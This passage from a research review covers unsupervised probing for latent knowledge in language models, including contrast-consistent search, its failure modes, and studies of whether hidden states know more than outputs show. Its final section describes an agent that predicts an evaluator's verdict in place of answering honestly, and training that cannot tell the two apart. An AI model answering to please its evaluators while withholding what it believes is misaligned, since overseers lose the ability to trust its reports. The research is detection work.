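Burns and colleagues tested six models of up to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after the researchers moved the cut-off so that each answer came up equally often. Logistic regression, which uses labels, reached 83.7 percent.

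The 4-point gain over the corrected answers was uneven across models. T5 gained almost 13 points, while RoBERTa lost 2. CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording than the models' answers were, and a probe trained on one task often worked on another. For example, probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across the datasets. This transfer is evidence against CCS learning a separate pattern for each dataset.

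Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, one of which put the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is weak evidence that UnifiedQA still knew the answers it was getting wrong. None of the other five models lost more than 3 points, and the prefix may simply have confused UnifiedQA, since a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. Models trained to answer wrongly on a cue allow a cleaner test.

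A less prominent experiment is better evidence that CCS can find something the outputs lack. Burns and colleagues put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of a prompt about a review, so that the model's output at the last token would not necessarily reflect the answer. In DeBERTa, that output was 71.6 percent accurate and CCS was 93.7 percent accurate.

### Anything that flips will do

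Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the best possible loss by tracking any division of the questions into two groups, whether or not it relates to truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss would be zero for every pair, but the probe's answers would reflect only the letter count. A second theorem uses a corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. It shows that for any probe and any two-way division of the questions, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and sorts the questions by that division.

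The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS would find them. A linear probe can use only what is in the hidden states, which are unlikely to encode letter counts. The result of CCS therefore depends on which flipping feature a model represents most prominently, and the loss gives no reason to expect that feature to be truth.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by asking whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Two simple clustering methods then sorted the reviews by the added word rather than by sentiment, so their accuracy fell to 50 percent. Many of the fifty CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, also sorted by the added word.

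The added word is the same in both halves of a pair, so it is not obvious how it could have this effect. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as "ends in 'positive' and has 'Banana'", each along its own direction. Write e for the answer in the text (+1 for "positive", −1 for "negative"), w for the added word (+1 for "Banana", −1 for "Shed") and r for the review's actual sentiment (+1 for positive, −1 for negative). The completed text is true when r and e match, so its truth value is r × e. If the dataset is balanced, the features behave as follows.

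| Feature | Values in the "positive" and "negative" halves | Effect of normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, e | +1 and −1 in every pair | Removed |
| Added word, w | The same in both halves | Still the same in both halves |
| Truth, r × e | +1 and −1 for a positive review, −1 and +1 for a negative one | Still opposite |
| Word and answer combined, w × e | +1 and −1 with "Banana", −1 and +1 with "Shed" | Still opposite |

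The last two rows have the same form, and the loss does not distinguish them. The flipping direction that Bürger and colleagues found for the word "not" is the same kind of combination.

Adding "Banana" to a text is unrealistic, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a character's opinion. They introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat the opinion several times before the effect was clear. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked an opinion, since a probe that only checked whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched would give the same results.

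In a subtler version, Alice stated no opinion about the text in question, but the prompt described her as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The simple clustering methods mostly still gave the right answer, as did all the methods on the instruction-tuned T5. Logistic regression, which uses labels, worked well in all of these experiments, so the information was in the hidden states. When the methods without labels failed, they had found a more prominent feature instead.

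### Does consistency do the work?

Burns and colleagues also tested a method that ignores the logic of truth, which should do worse than CCS if that logic is why CCS succeeds. They took the difference between the two normalized hidden states in each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Sorting the pairs by which side of zero they fell on along this direction gave 70.1 percent accuracy, about a point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA also agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

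Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found out why by training probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two loss terms at a time. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the confidence term had average accuracies of 81 to 100 percent, compared with 60 to 70 percent for those trained with only the consistency term. The confidence term was meant to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but it also pushes the probe toward directions with high variance, much as PCA does. The consistency term works less well alone because it is easy to satisfy along a direction where the hidden states barely vary. Every probability there is close to 0.5, so every pair adds up to about 1.

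Still, their results show that consistency can help. When they read the hidden state at the full stop after the answer, instead of at the answer itself, PCA scored 51 percent on statements about cities and CCS scored 98 percent. On Amazon reviews the scores were 53 and 93 percent. At the full stop, the direction of highest variance probably tracked something other than truth, and requiring the two halves to be opposites helped CCS avoid it. So whether plain clustering does as well as CCS depends partly on which token's hidden state is read.

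Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined how much of CCS's accuracy depends on training. Probes with random weights averaged about 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of that accuracy comes from the free choice of sign, which lets a probe that is right 30 percent of the time count as 70 percent accurate. The right baseline for CCS is therefore above 50 percent.

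Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had dropped only slightly on most datasets. Roger then tested the direction that Marks and Tegmark recommended, which is the difference between the average true and average false hidden states. Removing it lowered the accuracy of new probes to about 50 percent. The CCS directions had partly overlapped with this one but missed much of the information along it, so the 20 rounds did not show that the model stored truth in 20 separate places.

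The probes were also often inconsistent on new questions, classifying both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. Their loss was sometimes higher than 0.20, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. In a comment on Roger's post, Burns replied that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 percent still cuts the errors by a factor of five. Burns also doubted that the 20 directions were a serious problem if they all sorted statements into roughly the same two groups. That seems a fair reply for ordinary questions, where one can check the groups against labels, but it is less reassuring for questions nobody can answer, where the directions might sort the statements differently.

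### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before the search. They average the two hidden states in each pair, group the pairs whose averages are similar, and normalize each group separately. Averaging cancels truth, because one half of the pair is true and the other false, but it keeps the added word. One group should then contain the "Banana" pairs and another the "Shed" pairs. Within the "Banana" group, w is always +1, so w × e equals e, and normalization removes it.

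Random added words had reduced CCS to 53 percent accuracy on film reviews in Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues' method, cluster normalization, raised this to 77 percent, and it raised PCA from 51 to 81 percent. Logistic regression with labels reached 94 percent. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, cluster normalization raised CCS from 56 to 77 percent but barely changed PCA. The distraction was weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment on Alice and companies in any of three models.

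The repair works only if the group averages contain no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this assumption may need further study. If the groups separated positive reviews from negative ones, r would be constant within each group, so normalization would remove the information about the right answer just as it removes the added word.

Others changed what the search looks for. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the loss with a direct trade-off. For each direction they measured how far apart the two halves of a pair lie (σ_d²) and how far the sum of the two lies from zero (σ_m²), and minimized

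(λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. This averaged 75.6 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for CCS and 73.1 percent for PCA. But they chose λ using labelled data, so the comparison with methods that had no labels isn't quite fair. They also advise against reading the outputs of CCS as probabilities. On one dataset, the outputs looked far more confident for UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the question, than for its decoder, the part that writes the answer. Accuracy was 52 percent for the encoder and 98 percent for the decoder.

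Schouten and Bloem's version looks for the direction where the product of the two halves' scores is most negative on average, which happens when the scores are large and opposite in sign. The solution is exact, so it doesn't depend on random starting weights, and it gives a ranked list of directions instead of just one. A single direction that ranks far above the rest suggests that the pairs differ in only one respect.

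The list showed why CCS usually did little better than chance on COPA, a set of questions about the more likely cause or effect of an event. Two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with extreme scores on the top one and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second direction predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time. The method can therefore show that a dataset contains more than one flipping feature, but a person still has to work out which of them is truth.

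### Harder tests

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) extends consistency beyond single pairs. It describes a search for a whole set of true/false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The search uses the model's output probabilities rather than its hidden states, yet it was more accurate than CCS, so looking inside the model was no advantage in itself. On school mathematics problems, the search was 77 percent accurate and CCS was 67 percent accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 91 and 63 percent, even though CCS was given the best layer and the better sign.

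These benchmarks may make all such methods look better than they are. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that the usual datasets are balanced, contain no feature more prominent than truth, and include only questions with definite answers. They built datasets without these advantages and tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried a probe trained with labels on an easy task (which of two numbers is larger), hoping it would generalize to hard ones. They also combined the two approaches by training a single probe to fit the easy labels and minimize the CCS loss on the hard task.

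When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points. When the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, nearly every method, including the probe trained on easy labels, tracked political leaning more closely than correctness. A few reliable labels are evidently not enough to make a probe track truth when something else is more prominent.

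Unbalanced data cause a different problem. If the right answer to every training question is "Yes", all the "Yes" texts are true, and normalization subtracts truth along with the last word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had already noted that the original experiments used only balanced datasets, and a researcher needs to know the answers to balance a dataset. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did clearly worse after training only on correct solutions to mathematics problems, but as well as before, or better, after training only on incorrect ones, a result they call surprising.

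They also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, since real examples of malicious commands are likely to be rare. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and only on the 70-billion-parameter model, where it reached 0.87. On the smaller model it reached 0.67. For questions with no factual answer, such as political opinions, the methods gave scores about as confident as those for mathematics. The mixture of easy labels and consistency helped only sometimes.

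Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed. People would use these methods on questions they can't answer themselves, so they would have no labels for checking whether the probe had found the model's knowledge or something else.

### What would set truth apart?

In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, an essay published alongside the original work, Burns argued that it may be possible to recover even superhuman beliefs from a model without labels. Burns hoped that a model would represent only a handful of features that behave like truth, in which case a little extra information would be enough to pick out the model's own beliefs.

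Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to represent many sets of beliefs that can be as logically consistent as the truth, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps it predict text from the internet. Adding rules, such as that "A and B" is never more probable than A, would rule out "Banana" but not a character whose beliefs are consistent but false. A prompt can bring out such differences even if it contains no false statements. When Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims as the careful "Professor Smith", PCA was 79 percent accurate, compared with 66 percent under a plain prompt. Cluster normalization changed neither figure.

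Even a feature that belongs to the model rather than to a character may not correspond to truth. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that language models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. A probe that measured this consistency perfectly would still label a mistake as true if most of the relevant training texts contained it.

Logical consistency constrains how beliefs fit together, so it can't show whose beliefs they are or whether they match the world. The way a model uses its own estimate might distinguish it from its representations of other people's opinions. Alice's opinion should affect the model's predictions about what Alice will say, while the model's own estimate should affect its predictions whoever is speaking. A talk on the work of Farquhar and colleagues, also called *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, raises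 a similar possibility, that researchers could trace a model's internal computations to see whether its representation of truth has a different structure from those of other features. We don't yet know whether models have such a difference. If they don't, no amount of unlabelled data will let a probe distinguish what the model believes from what it expects someone else to say.

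## Does a model store more facts than its answers show?

People know the answers to ordinary factual questions, unlike the question of whether the diamond is still in the vault, so researchers can check whether a probe picks out right answers better than the model does. Some studies find that the probe does much better, and others find that it adds almost nothing, sometimes in the same models. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define the model's own answer differently.

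### Knowledge as ranking

A single reply is a poor test of what a model knows. It can change with the wording of the question, and a model that replies "NYC" may not also accept "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out*, therefore look at many possible answers to the same question. They give each answer a score, using information from the model, and count how often a right answer outscores a wrong one:

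K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A probe may get a high AUROC across many questions just by detecting which questions are easy, but that can't raise K. By this definition, a model knows a fact perfectly when K is 1 for every wording of the question.

K depends on which score is used. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

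In their worked example, they ask Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how four scores rate six possible answers. The second score adjusts the first for answer length.

| Answer | Right? | Token probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
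| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Token probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but it ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. P(True) does much better with "Volvo Buses", ranking it above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", though a tie counts as a failure. It ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones.

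But the probe's highest score is 0.465, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones. Like AUROC, K does not measure this kind of error.

### Answers the models never gave

Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison on about 1,700 questions asking for a spouse, manufacturer, record label or author, all of which are hard to guess. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, and had another language model judge which were right. If the samples did not include the reference answer, they added it. They trained a linear probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, by pairing the model's correct default answer with a wrong answer it sometimes gave.

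The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, so if the best external score had a K of 0.5, a gap of that size would put the probe at 0.7. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

P(True) was the strongest external score in every case, and it is the reason Llama's gap is small. The probe's lead over the other two scores was considerably larger in that model. If Gekhman and colleagues had measured only how likely the model was to produce each answer, Llama would have seemed to hide much more. (They also tried asking the models for a numerical confidence, which worked poorly in this setting.)

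In 9 percent of the questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not given that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2 percent when the researchers counted only questions where no right answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1 percent.

The probe's training works against choosing an answer merely because it is the only candidate the model hadn't written. The right answers in the training data were the model's own first choices, so a probe that relied on how readily the model produces an answer would have given low scores to answers the model hadn't written. The result is therefore hard to dismiss, although it comes from one wording of each question and from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

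Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. The models' default answers were right 21.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 22.3 percent for the most probable of the 1,000 samples and 23.7 percent for the probe's choice. When the reference answer was added to the candidates, the probe's choice was right 32.0 percent of the time, so most of this gain over the default answers depended on answers the models didn't produce. The probe also missed many right answers that were among the samples, since choosing a right answer whenever there was one would have given 44.3 percent.

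### Which output is the model's answer?

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) come to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. In 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, they computed the mean difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions, then used this direction to choose answers in multiple-choice tests. Three of the tests, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU, cover science and other school and university subjects.

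Researchers commonly use two methods to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from its outputs. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and researchers compare the probabilities of the letters. In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the options, and researchers compare how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the question. Cloze scores therefore partly reflect how common a wording is, which is the problem P(True) was meant to avoid.

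Across 12 models and three knowledge tests, the direction was less accurate than the best lettered output in all 36 combinations, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. It was more accurate than cloze scoring in 34 of them. With cloze scoring as the only baseline, the data would have supported the claim that models know more than they say. Lettered scoring seems the better baseline, because a model that picks the right answer when shown the options has expressed that answer in its output.

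Armstrong and colleagues may have used too few labelled questions, but even probes that matched the models' own accuracy found almost nothing extra on two multiple-choice tests. Armstrong and colleagues' direction did as well as logistic regression, but it still fell short of the models' own answers by 8.2 to 12.8 points when they used 200 questions instead of 50. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that were about as accurate as the models' own answers. On ARC-Challenge and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, those probes were at most 0.2 points more accurate than the models.

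This doesn't refute the results on spouses and record labels, because those questions are more obscure and offer no options to choose from. Gekhman and colleagues showed the model one candidate at a time in their P(True) prompt. Listing "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" together would be a stronger external test and might reduce the gap.

Their definition requires the internal score to beat every external score, but no experiment can try them all, so in practice "hidden" means hidden from the external scores that someone has tried. Even a probe trained on the complete list of next-token probabilities could count as an external score. That list almost determines the final hidden state, because a vocabulary contains far more tokens than a hidden state contains numbers. Real interfaces expose much less, but Fedzechkina and colleagues' image experiments suggest that even a few dozen of the top logits can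 contain more information than the answer uses.

### Counting what the hidden states add

Instead of comparing a probe with one output at a time, a researcher can combine everything available from outside and ask how much the hidden states improve the combination. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the improvement as

gain = AUROC(outside information + hidden states) − AUROC(outside information)

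Their outside information includes the prompt, the text of the answer, its token probabilities and how much repeated answers agree. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. In the open-ended task, a model had to name the catalogue identifier for a described attack technique or software weakness, and a nonexistent identifier counted as an error. On this task, hidden states added only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions they added 0.029 and 0.060, though the gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the outside information included its full response.

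The open-ended result is weak evidence about hidden states in general, because there was almost no room to improve the predictions. For Qwen, the identifier string alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. In the multiple-choice task, adding hidden states gave modest but reliable gains. Li and colleagues also found that hidden states on their own predicted errors better in the open-ended task than in the multiple-choice task, even though they added less there. A probe's high score therefore doesn't show that it has found anything hidden.

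Features of the prompt alone can predict whether a model will answer correctly almost as well as probes can. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested features including the broad category of the question, and its probes were only about 2.4 points more accurate than the best of them, a difference within the noise. The paper offers the plausible explanation that a model's hidden states must reflect whether it will refuse, because the model makes that decision, but need not reflect whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

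Villuri and colleagues likewise found that, for free-form answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did when tested on new kinds of problem. They also warn that rough rules for labeling answers as correct or incorrect can create a signal that the probe detects, and that this signal can remain when the probe is tested on new data.

Some studies compare a probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers, which is the weakest baseline. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters read 80 questions about cause and effect. The evidence stated in the questions contradicts common sense, as in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across the eight models, a linear probe found the answer that the evidence supports at least 96.9 percent of the time, while the models' yes-no answers stayed near chance.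 For DeepSeek-7B, the probe was right 97.5 percent of the time and the model's answers were right 47.5 percent of the time.

The gap doesn't shrink with scale. But on these questions the right answer is always the opposite of the commonsense one, so a probe trained on them could succeed by detecting the commonsense answer and reversing it. Chance-level answers can also come from a misplaced cut-off, as in the Qwen3-0.6B logic experiment. Distinguishing these cases from a verdict that never reaches the output requires looking at the logits as well as the answers.

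Villuri and colleagues turn this into a test for cases where a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Ranking by the logits | Ranking by the probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The verdict reaches the output, but the cut-off is in the wrong place |
| Near chance | Good | The model computes a verdict that its output does not reflect |
| Near chance | Near chance | There is no verdict that a linear probe can read |

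In one task, the model had to say whether an ant would end up at a given position after a series of moves on a grid. The wrong positions were correct for other routes, so they looked just as plausible. On long routes, the AUROC was 0.54 for the logits and 0.58 for the probe, which suggests the model had not computed the position. On short routes, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70. Neither signal was strong, but the probe found information on short routes that changing the cut-off on the logits could not recover.

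A poor external score can also make the gap look larger. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for probes, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for two external measures, P(True) and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when the same question is asked repeatedly. Some of the external scores are worse than chance (0.5), which is evidence that these ways of questioning the model failed. A better prompt might recover some of the difference.

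### Where the gap is large

The results differ on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues' direction beat the output there in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B.

Armstrong and colleagues found a clue to the cause when they computed a direction from the answers alone, without the questions. This direction kept 96 percent of the accuracy and also sorted ordinary true and false statements without further training. TruthfulQA's answers are often complete claims that can be judged true or false without the question, such as the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, whereas an answer such as "Volvo" cannot. The researchers suggest that the direction mostly detects whether the answer's text is true, and that the outputs of larger models come to match it. Directions from the different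 knowledge tests resembled one another but were almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction.

Park and colleagues found the same contrast with two linear probes that read the same hidden state. The knowledge probe predicts which option is right, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. The table gives each model's accuracy and how many points higher the knowledge probe scored. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, here with four answer options, and BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age.

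| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0 | +0.2 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 54.7 | +0.2 | 65.2 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K | 32.6 | +4.1 | 47.8 | +2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | +19.6 | 58.8 | +21.3 |
| BBQ-Age | 59.9 | +29.3 | 83.2 | +9.3 |

Some of the gains on BBQ may come from the probes' training rather than from knowledge the model already had. The correct answer to about half of BBQ's questions is "undetermined", because the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose this option in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the probes chose it in 38 to 51 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers overrides what the model knows. But a probe trained on BBQ can also learn from the labels how often "undetermined" is correct on this test.

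The two probes define different sets of directions. If the model always chose the option its hidden state marks as right, the two sets would give the same scores. On the tests with large gaps, the angle between the two sets was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 degrees in the later ones, about the same as between random directions. Across eight tests, larger angles went with larger gaps in Llama (a rank correlation of 0.98). The correlation in Qwen was weaker (0.62) and could be due to chance.

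Park and colleagues then edited the hidden states so that the model's choice would follow the knowledge probe. With a single knowledge direction k and a single prediction direction p of length 1, and leaving out constants, the edit is

h′ = h + (k·h − p·h) p

If the knowledge score k·h is 2 and the prediction score p·h is −1, the edit adds 3p to h. This raises the prediction score to 2 and leaves the part of h at right angles to p unchanged. The actual method does this for all the answer options at once.

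Applying the edit at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the probe's 76.3. Qwen's accuracy rose from 58.8 to only 64.1 percent, although its probe had reached 80.1. So the prediction directions influence what the model chooses. The improvement is weaker evidence that the model already held the knowledge, because the edit passes the knowledge probe's output to the model, including anything the probe learned from its labels. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without answer options, the edit raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

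A probe can miss much of a model's ability, as it did on the mathematics problems. Qwen got 47.8 percent right when it had to pick an option immediately, and the knowledge probe, which reads the model's hidden state, got 50.3 percent. When Qwen answered in its own words, without the edit, it got 91.6 percent, presumably because it could work through the problem.

### When a probe and a model disagree

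When a probe is more accurate than a model, one possible explanation is that the model knows the truth but says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how often this happens. In one of their examples, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

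They call such a case "deception", meaning only that the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, not that the model intends to mislead anyone. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure, so the probe does better mainly because it is less overconfident. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe do well on different questions, and the probe is more accurate overall if it does well on more of them.

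Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. These are GPT-J's accuracies on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Model | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-no questions from web searches | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely contradicted each other confidently. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The model's accuracy on CREAK was close to 50 percent, and a misplaced cut-off could at least partly explain this. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to better calibration on uncertain answers. They used one prompt format per experiment and expect better prompts to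 change how often each kind of disagreement occurs, especially on CREAK.

The "combined" column comes from a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. Adding the model's own output to the probe's raised accuracy on SciQ by almost two points, so the output contained information that this linear probe missed. "Internal" and "external" knowledge are therefore better thought of as overlapping than as one containing the other.

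Probes also have an advantage because they learn from labelled examples, while the model usually answers without any. Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL further on questions with their correct answers. It then beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. This suggests that some of what looks like hidden knowledge comes from the probe's access to labels, though the comparison is imperfect because further training can change what a model knows.

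### Reading the right token, and the right skill

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer in full sentences, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Most earlier probes had read the last token. Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness was strongest at the words that give the answer, here "Hartford". For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, moving the probe there raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

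An external score based on the least likely token also improved, from 0.63 to 0.75, when it was computed only on the answer's own words. Llama-3-8B had a smaller gap on the same questions, with 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for the external score. On Winobias, which tests for gender stereotypes, the same model's probe reached 0.93, while the best external score was only 0.63. The large gaps again appear where a stereotype or a popular belief competes with the right answer.

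Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers per question and let the probe choose one. This helped most when the model usually gave a wrong answer or had no clear favorite, and accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some of these groups. The model already got few of these questions right, so the probe had little accuracy to lose, and the gains overstate what it would add over a whole test. The results do show that a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer even when a probe can use its hidden states to pick out a right answer that it gives only occasionally. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict likely words may favor a common answer over a correct one.

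They also trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but when they subtracted the AUROC of the best external score on the same questions, most of the apparent transfer disappeared. What remained was mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts for two sets of trivia questions. A probe that seems to detect correctness in general may therefore be detecting uncertainty that is already present in the logits. To detect knowledge that the logits don't reveal, a researcher probably needs labelled examples that require the same skill.

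### Stored but out of reach

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) describes linear models that estimate economic statistics from a language model's hidden states. With a few dozen labelled examples, these models' estimates were often more accurate than the numbers the language models wrote, particularly for less common statistics. Some linear models trained on other statistics were also more accurate than the written numbers on a statistic for which they had no labels. The pattern held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. A language model might plausibly represent roughly how prosperous a region is without being able to produce the exact figure.

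For named facts, Calderon and colleagues suggest that a fact may seem accessible only through a model's internals because the question doesn't provide the context in which the model learned it. This explanation doesn't involve anything that only a probe could find. In the frontier models they tested, rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones, with a gap of a few percentage points, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Models also struggled with questions that reversed the order in which the source text had mentioned two things, but when given a list of options, they recognized the right answers to these questions as reliably as they did for other questions.

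This fits the Volvo example, where Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" but P(True) scored it level with the top wrong answer. It also fits the strong performance of lettered scoring, since recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. A direct test would take the facts that the probe ranked first but the models never produced, and put before each question the text that precedes the fact in a source such as Wikipedia. If the models then answered correctly, their earlier failures would have been due only to how the question was asked.

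## Can internals expose knowledge that a model withholds?

Friedl and colleagues proved that rewarding a model for honest answers does not guarantee that it will stay honest on questions nobody can check, however good the feedback is. This result is a reason to examine the model's hidden states as well as its answers, though the proof depends on a strong assumption about training.

### Two agents that training can't tell apart

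Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess, so that for every other possible answer ŷ,

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o)

Here Y is what the question asks about, y is the agent's answer, o is what the agent observes, and P comes from the agent's own beliefs about the world. A football referee who disallows a good goal because he wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes is honest but not truthful. An agent that is capable enough and has enough information will guess correctly, so its honest answers are also true. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a way to train honesty.

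The difficulty comes with questions that the evaluator gets wrong. In one of their examples, an agent labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer gives feedback. Suppose the engineer judges every training example correctly but would miss a subtle flaw elsewhere. An "evaluation simulator" predicts the engineer's verdict, much as the human simulator does in the diamond example. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator would answer as follows.

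| Code | Is it correct? | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
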